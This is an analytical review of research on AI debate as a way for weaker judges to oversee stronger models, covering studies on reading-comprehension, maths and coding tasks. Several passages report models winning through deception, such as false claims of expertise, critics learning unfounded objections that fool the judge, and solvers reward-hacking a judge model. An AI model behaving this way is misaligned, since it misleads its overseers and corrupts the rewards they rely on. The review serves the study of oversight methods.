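The effect was weaker when a different model chose the arguments. Khan and colleagues replaced the scoring model with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions. The GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate, and its accuracy was less closely linked to the debaters' skill. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers reused the ratings from the original tournament, and the new scoring model may have changed how persuasive the debaters were. But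 it suggests that some of the original gain came from selecting arguments with a copy of the judge, which could pick out those the judge would find convincing, including well-supported ones the debater might not have chosen.

### How far does the trend extend?

The experiment tested only a limited range of persuasiveness, especially for the strongest model. Khan and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving beyond best-of-16. The match results suggest that it had almost stopped by best-of-8, since no version won more than 51% of the time in matches between the best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 versions. The researchers note that they made the best-of-32 version's writing more random, which may have cancelled out the benefit of extra attempts. We don't know how accuracy would have changed if these debaters had become much more persuasive. Training a model to win debates could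 change it far more than choosing among arguments it already writes.

Another limit is that the models' training in honesty may have weakened their defence of false answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the 2025 study of moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. On a reading question, a model that has understood the story will usually believe the correct answer. Its advantage when arguing for that answer may therefore come partly from its belief and partly from better evidence in the text.

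This could even explain why the advantage grew with ratings. A more capable model is more likely to recognise that its assigned answer is false, so reluctance to defend falsehoods could hold it back more often. If so, the trend might weaken or disappear among models willing to deceive. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. They tried using GPT-4-Base as a debater to avoid the effects of honesty training, but it followed instructions too poorly.

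### A replication and a dispute about the title

Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, repeated the basic comparison using the original researchers' code. GPT-4-Turbo took every role and answered 40 questions under each condition, at a total cost of about $60:

| Condition | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 40% |
| Consultant with the false answer | 32.5% |
| Consultant with the true answer | 97.5% |
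| Debate | 82.5% |
| Debate with questions from the judge | 75% |
| Judge reads the story | 85% |

Debate was again far better than no help. The two consultancy figures average 65%, although Fleming's table mistakenly gives 57.5%. The consultant won 97.5% of the time when arguing for the true answer and 67.5% when arguing for the false one, for an overall win rate of 82.5%. With that overall win rate, judges in consultancy could be right at most 67.5% of the time.

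With 40 questions, the standard error for debate is about 6 percentage points, which is too large to tell whether debate was almost as good as reading the story. Fleming also left out best-of-N sampling to see whether debate would work without it. The replication supports the finding that debate helps judges who can't read the story, but it doesn't test whether accuracy rises with the debaters' ratings.

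That distinction matters because the original title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, sounds like a general law. Soon after publication, a reader objected online that people who saw only the title, including people working on AI policy, might conclude that persuasive AI is good for truth in general, and suggested changing "leads" to "led". Another reader thought the title acceptable, since listing every condition would make it too long, but objected that the abstract said debate consistently helped judges without mentioning that the experiment used one dataset and gave the debaters information the judges lacked.

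The researchers replied that they had tried to keep the abstract accurate and short, and agreed to add the missing conditions. In the revised abstract, they name QuALITY and explain that the judges lacked the text but were otherwise as capable as the debaters. Khan and colleagues kept the title in their last revision, in July 2024.

The objection to the title seems right, and changing one word would have met it. The researchers report in their appendix that in earlier trials without a hidden text, debate helped on only one of ten benchmarks. The consultancy results also show that more persuasive models can lead to less truthful answers when nobody argues back.

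### Later experiments with hidden texts

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of comparing different models by using one model for every role and changing only the strategy each debater was told to follow. The researchers started with 35 strategies, written as short instructions, in seven categories such as logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. The debaters argued about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. After each tournament, the researchers dropped the lower-rated half of the strategies in each category, and a model wrote new ones based on the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations.

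In one run, with a small version of the model Qwen 2.5, the correlation between a strategy's rating and judge accuracy on new questions was 0.892. Differences between underlying models can't explain this, because the run used only one. But it used just ten questions. It also included a category of deliberately bad strategies, such as using incoherent arguments and logical fallacies, in which the researchers kept the losers instead of the winners. Very bad debaters can produce a strong correlation by losing often and confusing the judge, even if persuasiveness makes no difference to the judge's accuracy among the good ones.

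In a run with 100 questions, logical strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. By then, the typical deceptive instruction was to claim great expertise and insist that leading authorities overwhelmingly agreed. Such claims won debates even though they are no evidence of what happened in a short story. Reedi and colleagues concluded that developers should not make persuasion the only goal, because doing so can reward deception.

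Reedi and colleagues also tried selecting pairs of strategies by how often they led the judge to the true answer. This worked well on the questions used for selection but sometimes much less well on new ones. With the small model and only three questions, accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower on new questions than on old ones, while strategies selected for persuasion did slightly better on new questions. With 100 questions, there was almost no difference between the two methods for the small model. Selecting for persuasion may therefore be useful when very few answers are known, but its advantage seems to shrink as more become available.

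*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, each as both a debater and a judge. The models varied widely in general ability, measured by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The researchers rated judges on finding the true answer and debaters on preventing judges from finding it. On QuALITY, with the story hidden from the judges, more capable judges had higher ratings, but more capable debaters had about the same ratings as less capable ones. The debaters' general ability therefore made little difference to how often the judge was right.

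Engels and colleagues found that judges did not become more accurate as debaters became more capable, which is hard to reconcile with the rising accuracy that Khan and colleagues found. But Engels and colleagues measured debaters by general ability, which is not the same as skill at winning debates, and they did not use best-of-N to make debaters more persuasive. They also used only 20 questions from each dataset, so they could have missed a modest improvement. Still, their result suggests that general ability alone does not explain the earlier trend.

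Both experiments used models from early 2025 or before, which are much weaker than current ones. Today's models might find the decisive passage in a story more reliably, but they might also be better at using genuine quotations to argue for a false answer. Their advantage when arguing for the true answer could therefore be larger or smaller than it was for the models tested in 2024.

Hiding a text also creates only an information gap. Carro and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no existing experiment, including their own, fully reproduces the gap expected between people and far more capable AI systems. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can read the passage. They take this as a sign that some of the benefit comes from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge rather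 than helping the judge check an answer.

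## Does the result hold when the judge has the same information as the debaters?

The evidence so far suggests that the result mostly does not hold. In two experiments where judges could see everything the debaters saw, the judges' accuracy did not clearly rise with the debaters' ratings. It did rise in a third experiment, after the researchers had trained the judge on debates.

Whether accuracy rises with ratings is separate from whether debate helps a judge on average. Suppose a judge working alone is right 80% of the time. If the judge is right 65% of the time with weak debaters and 75% with strong ones, accuracy rises with skill even though debate makes the judge less accurate. If accuracy is 85% with either, debate helps but skill makes no difference. Valentine, who worked on the story tournament with Khan, noted that they had tested the trend only on QuALITY, and wanted to see it tested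 on other datasets even if debate did not beat a judge answering alone.

### Nine tasks, three with a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and had judges choose between two answers. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The text was a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article or, for a version of GPQA, a test of very hard science questions, an expert's explanation of the answer. Five *closed* tasks, in which nothing was hidden from the judge, covered ordinary GPQA, general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics and artificial logic puzzles. The ninth task combined text with images that everyone could see.

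With Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater, debate beat consultancy on both the hidden-text and the closed tasks. But on the closed tasks, debate did not consistently make judges more accurate than they were when answering alone. GPT-3.5 became more accurate (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 became less accurate. Kenton and colleagues thought that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn from the debates, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from because it was judging copies of itself. That leaves the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the best guide, and they suggest a small benefit or none.

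Kenton and colleagues also tried *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers, and *open debate*, in which an opponent then argues for the other answer. The model preferred the correct answer on 84% of closed questions. When it chose wrongly, judges caught the mistake much more often in open debate than in open consultancy, but they also rejected more of its correct choices. On closed tasks, the best judge was about equally accurate in both formats, and weaker judges were less accurate in open debate.

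### A small rise with hidden texts and no clear trend without them

To test the trend, Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and a best-of-4 version of Gemini Pro 1.5. Each debater wrote a single opening argument without seeing its opponent's, so there were no rebuttals. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged a sample of 512 pairings, drawn equally from each dataset.

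On the hidden-text tasks, the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, though the increase was smaller and less consistent than Khan and colleagues had found. On the closed tasks, the debaters had similar ratings and the judge was about as accurate with each, with no clear trend. Every debater did better arguing for the true answer than for the false one, but on the closed tasks this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's rating.

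The sample was too small to rule out a modest trend. Most of these debaters could not process images, so the pairings presumably came from the eight text tasks, with 64 from each. If so, each of the ten pairs of debaters met about 32 times on the closed tasks. A win rate from 32 contests has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

Based on its rating, Gemini Pro 1.5 appeared to be more persuasive with best-of-4 sampling. But when Kenton and colleagues went back to one attempt per argument in their main experiment, judge accuracy did not fall substantially.

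### Why the abstract leaves a different impression

Kenton and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose with stronger debaters on hidden-text tasks but showed no clear trend on closed ones. They write in their abstract that "stronger debater models increase judge accuracy", though more modestly than in earlier work, and in their conclusion that this holds "across tasks", which a reader could easily take to mean a modest rise on every kind of task.

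The statement can be true on average without being true for every task. If accuracy rose by 8 percentage points on each of the three hidden-text tasks and stayed flat on the five closed ones, the average rise would be 3 points. The average is a poor guide here because only the closed tasks test a reasoning gap. Kenton and colleagues are more careful in the body of the paper, where they say the earlier finding may not generalise robustly beyond QuALITY.

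### School mathematics with seven debaters

In *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*, Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024) repeated the closed-task test on school mathematics. They generated 100 wrong answers with worked solutions, so that each question had a right and a wrong answer to defend. Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all debated one another in single-turn debates. The four judges were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

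The researchers found no positive relation between the debaters' ratings and judge accuracy. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

GPT-4o was one of the most capable models in the group, yet it was rated fifth, sixth or last of the seven, depending on the judge. A rating that puts GPT-4o below GPT-3.5 Turbo on mathematics probably doesn't measure skill at finding mistakes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a high rating can be uninformative when everyone sees the question. It is weaker evidence about debaters that win by exposing errors, because these debaters may not have been winning that way.

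### A judge trained on debates

Most models have had far more practice answering questions than judging arguments. In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, the researchers trained judges on debates between copies of GPT-4o on 500 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, law and history. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each judge on the same questions and correct answers, without the debates.

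On new questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini judges were both about 6 percentage points more accurate with debate than their counterparts without it. The trained GPT-3.5 judge's accuracy also rose with the debaters' ratings. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge did worse with every debater than the no-debate comparison did, but it ranked the debaters in a similar order.

A reader pointed out that the judge had trained on GPT-4o's debates, so it may have been less accurate with other debaters because their arguments were less familiar. Accuracy would then rise with ratings because GPT-4o was also among the strongest debaters. The reply was that the ratings stayed about the same with an untrained judge, and that training a separate judge on each model's debates would probably give the same trend. The first point doesn't resolve the objection, because the accuracy figures still came from the judge trained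 on GPT-4o's debates.

Best-of-4 sampling did not significantly change GPT-4o's rating in this experiment, so the trend depends on differences between models and could reflect their general ability as much as their persuasiveness.

### From eleven defeats to clear gains

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results on coding problems and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. The debaters chose their own positions. In one design, two models each proposed a solution and debated before a weaker judge. In the other, one model proposed a solution and a second criticised it. The judge could accept or reject each solution, so it could decide that both debaters were wrong.

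The 16 conditions covered two sets of problems, two families of models, both designs, and one or four attempts at each speech. Judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 conditions, equally accurate in four, and more accurate in one. Judges who saw the solutions but no speeches did at least as well in nearly every condition.

The biggest failures came when both solutions were wrong. On the coding problems with two proposers, GPT-5-nano reached the right verdict in 11% of such cases after debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. This failure can't occur in the rated contests, because one of the two answers is always true.

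*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later reported much better results. One model proposed a solution, a critic from the same model family agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were competitive programming, the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and olympiad-level mathematics.

They scored judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 61% of the solutions were correct, a judge that accepted everything would have 61% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

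| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
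| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy significantly in five of the eight rows. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate was ahead by about 0.05 or more in just four rows, and the gain for gpt-oss on mathematics disappears. Debate had beaten consultancy there only because the consultant's speeches made the judge worse.

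Using macro-F1 doesn't explain the gains. One reader worried that it could favour debate merely because judges accept fewer solutions after hearing a critic. Elasky and colleagues calculated that random judges with the same acceptance rates would differ by only about 0.01 on the coding problems, far less than the 0.14 in the table for the larger Qwen models. Ordinary accuracy also rose, by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points in the first three rows.

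Several other things had changed since February. The models were more capable, each debate concerned only one solution, and the problems were harder and had more reliable answer keys. Elasky and colleagues emphasise the judge's ability. They argue that a judge above some threshold, which varies by subject, checks the critic's points, while a judge below it only summarises them. This is plausible, but no experiment changed only the judge.

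Elasky and colleagues looked for this difference in the transcripts of the logic and coding debates. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict in consultancy, it had checked the solution for itself 67–82% of the time, depending on the format. With a critic present, this fell to 16–31%. The three more capable judges still checked the solution in at least 90% of their correct verdicts after debates. The critics that failed to help were also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Both problems occurred in the same two pairings, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

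Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. For Qwen3.5-35B, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop occurs because the questions critics get wrong are harder, but Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the judge was probably often just endorsing the critic's verdict.

These experiments measure debate's average benefit and don't show whether accuracy rises with ratings. The critic could agree with the proposer, so the debaters had no fixed sides and no win rates from which to calculate ratings. The reader who questioned macro-F1 also thought the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial. Accuracy after such debates depends largely on how often the critic is right, which differs from how persuasive it is.

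### Selecting for wins when everyone sees the problem

The February experiments give some evidence about what happens as speeches become more convincing. On the ARC-AGI puzzles with one proposer, choosing the best of four speeches raised GPT-5-nano's accuracy in debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, but lowered it in consultancy from 78.0% to 75.0%. On the coding problems with one proposer, however, selection slightly favoured consultancy with both families of models.

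The research group Arcadia Alignment applied stronger selection in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, and an open-weight Qwen model judged them. The researchers then calculated the effect of keeping only the solution that the judge found most convincing out of several.

On the programming problems, selection without a critic raised the proposer's win rate but lowered the share of its solutions that were correct. With a critic, selection raised that share instead. On the visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. Also selecting the most damaging criticisms made no measurable difference, although a small effect would have been hard to detect.

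These results are encouraging, but the proposer chose its own answer, so it could win more often by being right more often, which a debater with an assigned answer can't do. Selecting models for winning can therefore improve their solutions without increasing the advantage of arguing for the correct answer, which determines judge accuracy in rated debates.

### The judge may already know the answer

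A judge that can't read a story has to rely on the debaters, but a judge that can see a mathematics problem may solve it alone. If this explains the missing trend, changing the debaters should change few verdicts, and the trend should reappear on questions the judge can't answer alone.

Suppose the judge is sure of its answer to three-quarters of the questions and lets the arguments decide the rest. A debater that wins 76% of the contests decided by argument wins only half of the others, because it argues each side equally often. Its overall win rate is 56.5%, so its rating lead shrinks from about 200 points to 45. If better debaters raise the judge's accuracy by 16 percentage points on the questions decided by argument, they raise it by only 4 percentage points overall. Accuracy still rises by about the same amount per rating point, but the ratings cover such a narrow range that a small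 experiment would probably miss the rise.

Kenton and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They also found that asking judges to reason step by step before answering made no difference or lowered accuracy. They suspect that this led weaker judges to trust their own reasoning over the debaters' better arguments. But the debaters' arguments must have changed some of Gemini Pro 1.5's verdicts, because it was less accurate on closed tasks after a debate than when answering alone.

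Carro and colleagues compared judges with more and less knowledge, using debates about scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. The five commercial models used as judges already gave the right answer 85–93% of the time before the debate, and only one improved significantly. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above guessing. Their starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. These results support the idea that debate helps most when judges know little, but one model wrote all the arguments, so the experiment can't show whether judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive.

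### False answers may be hard to defend

If a false answer to a closed question is hard to defend, even a weak debater should win with the true one, so a better debater could do little to improve the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues found that the true side's advantage was especially common on closed tasks. Khan and colleagues had trouble getting models to defend false answers on general-knowledge tests. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models argue better for positions they hold, which may be one reason.

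However, debate often did not make judges more accurate on closed tasks than they were alone, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The false side was evidently persuasive enough to cause mistakes. A large correct-answer advantage is also ambiguous, because a judge who already knows the answer will favour the true side however well the other side argues. Researchers would have to look at questions the judge gets wrong when answering alone to separate the two explanations.

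### The debaters may be too similar

A trend is hard to see if the debaters have nearly the same ratings. In that case, a wider range of debaters or many more contests should reveal it. The closed-task ratings fit this explanation, since they were close together and came from few contests.

The school-mathematics experiment is some evidence against it, because the seven debaters differed greatly in general ability and still no positive trend appeared. But debaters who differ in ability may still have similar ratings, and their ratings may not reflect mathematical skill. A better test would vary how well a single model argues, as best-of-N does, and check that its win rate changes.

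### The judge may not follow the reasoning

A debater can expose a mistake and still lose if the judge doesn't understand the explanation. If this is the main obstacle, we would expect to find that the honest side had identified the error in many of the debates it lost, and that a more capable or better-trained judge produces a clearer trend.

Kenton and colleagues examined 24 closed-task debates in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error. The mistakes in the 12 debates about common misconceptions had more varied causes. Six of the questions were ambiguous enough for the dishonest debater to reinterpret them in its favour, and only two of the mistakes were due to the honest debater arguing poorly. More persuasive honest debaters might have won some of the 24 debates, but on the logic puzzles they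 had often already correctly identified the decisive flaw in their opponent's argument.

The gains from training judges and from using more capable judges fit this explanation, as does a test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model quickly learned to tell correct mathematical solutions from incorrect ones, but made slow progress when its reward depended on convincing a fixed judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. They also found that an extra round of rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge but not the standard one, so weak judges can sometimes use additional arguments.

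The judge's own knowledge and its difficulty in following arguments seem to be the most important of these explanations. Both can apply, since a strong judge may not need the debate and a weak one may not understand it. A trend is most likely to appear with a judge that can't find the answer alone but can recognise a good argument for it. To test this, researchers could do three things that none of these experiments combined: fix the judge, choose questions it answers no better than chance, and vary the persuasiveness of a single debater model.

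## What happens to judges' accuracy when models are trained to win debates?

Training is a harder test of debate than comparing existing models, because it adapts a model's arguments to the judge. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes many responses, each response gets a score called a *reward*, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward depends on the judge's verdict, training favours arguments that win, whether or not they are true.

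Best-of-N sampling applies less pressure than training, because it can only select from arguments the model already writes. Suppose a model uses a misleading but very effective type of argument once in 10,000 attempts. Best-of-16 has only a 0.16% chance of finding one among its candidates. Training can make such arguments slightly more common after each success, until the model uses them in every debate.

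Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training. Like best-of-N versions of a single model, checkpoints allow a cleaner comparison than a tournament among different models.

### Training without an opponent

Developers often train models on people's ratings of their responses, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Nobody argues against the model, so RLHF resembles consultancy. Wen and others (2024) found that this training can make models more convincing without making them more correct. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) cites that result and describes consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF.

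If approval rises while correctness stays the same, people may be accepting more wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and people approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. Training raises that rate to 75%, but half of the answers are still wrong. Even if people now approve every correct answer, they must also approve half of the wrong ones.

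*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating, a 48% increase. On one of the benchmarks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading but technically true statements. Debate might prevent this if an opponent makes such habits a disadvantage.

### The first trained debaters

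Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained debaters based on Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had often failed to engage with their opponents, each debater wrote a single statement without seeing the other side's.

The reward was the logarithm of the odds the judge gave to the debater's answer. If the judge was 80% confident in one answer, the odds were 4 to 1, so the reward was 1.39 for the winning argument and −1.39 for the losing one. Ratings rose with training, and best-of-N sampling raised them further. Radhakrishnan read roughly 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought training had improved the model's choice of evidence.

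Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions. On 500 other questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%. The first judge had therefore learned to use arguments better, rather than merely picking up patterns in the questions.

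Arnesen and colleagues write that Radhakrishnan's experiment failed to show a significant increase in judge accuracy from training models to debate, and the original results support them. The rise from 73.1% to 77.7% compares stages of the judge's training, averaged over all the debaters. Radhakrishnan also plotted accuracy against the debaters' ratings and found no strong effect.

When the debaters were unequal, the judge's accuracy also depended heavily on whether the stronger one had the true answer, though this mattered less after the judge's training. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models were not yet capable enough to show a benefit from better debating.

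### A four-point gain from self-play

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to find that training debaters made a judge more accurate. They used the same kind of questions, about a story hidden from the judge, but their debates had two rounds, so each debater could respond to the other. The debaters were versions of a fairly small model, Llama 3 8B. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had first trained on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Before that training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although half of the consultants were defending false answers.

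On each of the debater's turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward was the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer, averaged over the debates that followed the speech. Suppose the debates following one speech end with confidence of 70% and 60%, and those following the other end with 50% and 40%. The rewards are then 65% and 45%, so training makes the first speech more likely.

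Arnesen and colleagues modified *direct preference optimisation*, a method that trains a model on pairs of responses. The usual version records only which response is better. Their version uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference between the two responses' rewards into a strength of preference. With their settings, if the first speech's reward is 0.2 higher, the model is trained to prefer it with 80% probability.

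The fully trained debater beat the starting version in 82.5% of contests, a lead of about 270 Elo points. When each version debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained one (p < 10⁻⁶). Across the test's 433 questions, that is a net gain of about 17 correct verdicts if each question counts once. This is too few to produce such a small p-value, so the calculation presumably included several verdicts per question. The size of the gain on new questions is probably less certain than one would expect from the p-value.

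The gain is also small compared with the rise in ratings. Judge accuracy in debates averaged 77%, and near that level an extra 4 percentage points corresponds to about 40 points of correct-answer advantage. The lead of 270 points overstates the improvement in a single debate, because the researchers decided each contest on the judge's average confidence over two debates with the sides swapped. But even if the real improvement was only half as large, or 135 points, the correct rating would have risen by about 155 points and the incorrect rating by about 115, so most of the new skill would have helped true and false answers alike.

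With training, the consultants' win rate rose from 36% to about 50%, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, the consultants' win rate must have risen by about 14 percentage points for both false and true answers.

Arnesen and colleagues also tested stronger forms of consultancy to find out what made debate work:

| Format | What the judge sees | Judge accuracy, averaged over checkpoints |
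|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, with a true or false answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both consultants together, neither answering the other | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters who can answer each other | 77% |

Most of debate's lead over single consultancy came from judges hearing both sides, not from refutation. Judges were as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-round ones. The remaining 2 percentage points of the lead may not come from refutation either, because the debaters had trained with an opponent and the consultants without one.

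Training with an opponent did seem to produce better habits. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting version. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that trend was barely significant, and it mostly repeated the same quotations in its second speech. The debaters' success also carried over from the GPT-4-Turbo judge to an untrained GPT-4o judge, with a correlation of 0.98 between their win rates under the two. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so they had probably learned more about the weaknesses of one particular judge. However, both judges come from the same developer, and arguments that exploit a weakness they share would also carry over.

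### Training models to propose their own answers

In both of these experiments, researchers told the models which answers to defend. In 2026, several researchers began training models that chose their own answers. This adds a second measure of success, because a model can learn to solve more problems while its judge becomes better or worse at recognising correct solutions.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the harder problems from a competition mathematics dataset. One copy of the model, the proposer, wrote a solution. Another, the critic, criticised it, and a smaller Llama model decided whether the solution was valid. In a longer version, the proposer could reply to the critic, and the critic then gave the final response.

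The researchers compared debate with two ways of training a proposer alone. In one, the judge provided the reward without hearing from a critic. In the other, which they expected to work best, the reward came from the answer key. With the weak judge, the accuracy of proposers trained through debate was between these two. When the judge was the same Qwen model as the debaters, all the methods gave similar results, probably because this judge was almost perfect from the start.

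The weak judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps in the longer version of debate. The critic had learned to make unfounded criticisms that the judge believed, so the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The same happened more slowly with the stronger judge. Both judges became less accurate even though everyone could see the problem and an opponent could answer the critic.

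The proposer could keep improving because its training compared solutions to the same problem. For each problem, the researchers ran eight debates and subtracted the average reward from each solution's reward. Suppose six of the eight solutions are correct, and the judge accepts correct ones 90% of the time and incorrect ones 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.75, so correct solutions score 0.15 above average and incorrect ones 0.45 below. If the critic then reduces the acceptance rates to 30% and 10%, the average falls to 0.25. Training still favours correct solutions, but the differences shrink to a third of their size, 0.05 and 0.15.

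Wells and colleagues suggest that a less accurate judge may be acceptable if developers only want the proposer's solutions and will not hold debates after training. This is reasonable for that purpose, but it abandons debate as a way to check answers. If critics eventually made the judge reject correct and incorrect solutions equally often, the proposer would also stop learning to produce correct solutions.

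The researchers attribute the problem to the debate's rules. The critic earned a reward only by getting a solution rejected, even a correct one, and it always spoke last. Possible remedies include penalising critics when the proposer can show their objections are unfounded, and having both sides write their final statements at the same time. The results come from one run of each method, and the researchers had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the method without a critic. They therefore treat the rise in the proposer's accuracy as an early sign that debate training can work.

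### Better rewards before training begins

Elasky and colleagues tested, without training any models, whether a critic helps a weak judge label solutions correctly, since those labels could later serve as rewards. In the three pairings where debate clearly helped on logic and coding problems, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often in debate than in consultancy. It rejected correct solutions about equally often in both.

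This makes judges less likely to accept wrong solutions, which Elasky and colleagues consider more harmful than rejecting correct ones because it rewards flawed reasoning during training, whereas rejecting a correct solution only withholds a reward. They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single criticism may be enough and would use less compute. They suggest checking, before debate is used for training, that the critic recognises correct solutions better than the judge does and that the judge verifies the critic's claims.

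Such a check describes the models only at the start of training. The critics in this experiment had never been rewarded for swaying the judge. Wells and colleagues trained critics with that reward, and those critics made their judge reject more correct solutions. A judge that passes the check may therefore need to be tested again as the critic learns.

### Can a critic protect the judge?

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, reports a better result for the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a judge model provides the reward. Reward hacking means earning higher rewards without doing the task better.

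The researchers trained a model of about the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The researchers used two training methods. In one, the judge saw only the model's solution, and in the other it also saw a short criticism by another copy of the model. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

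Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. The judge became steadily worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained the same non-mathematical attempt to influence the judge. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

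Training with a critic raised peak accuracy only slightly. Solvers reached 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between having no critic and having an answer key. The researchers rightly put more weight on how long accuracy lasted, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably keep training after it had begun to fall.

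Part of this stability may have come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate because training two players at once was otherwise unstable. Also, only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Both changes would delay reward hacking even if the critic had no effect. But solvers trained with a critic had not developed the same exploits by the end of training, which suggests that the critic also discouraged those exploits.

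Win rates in self-play can't show whether debaters are improving, because the solver and critic may improve at the same rate. The researchers therefore matched solvers with critics from slightly earlier and later checkpoints. The critic improved during roughly the first quarter of training and the solver during the first 40%. After that, neither consistently beat earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers saw no clear cycles, but they compared only checkpoints close together in training, so they could have missed slower ones.

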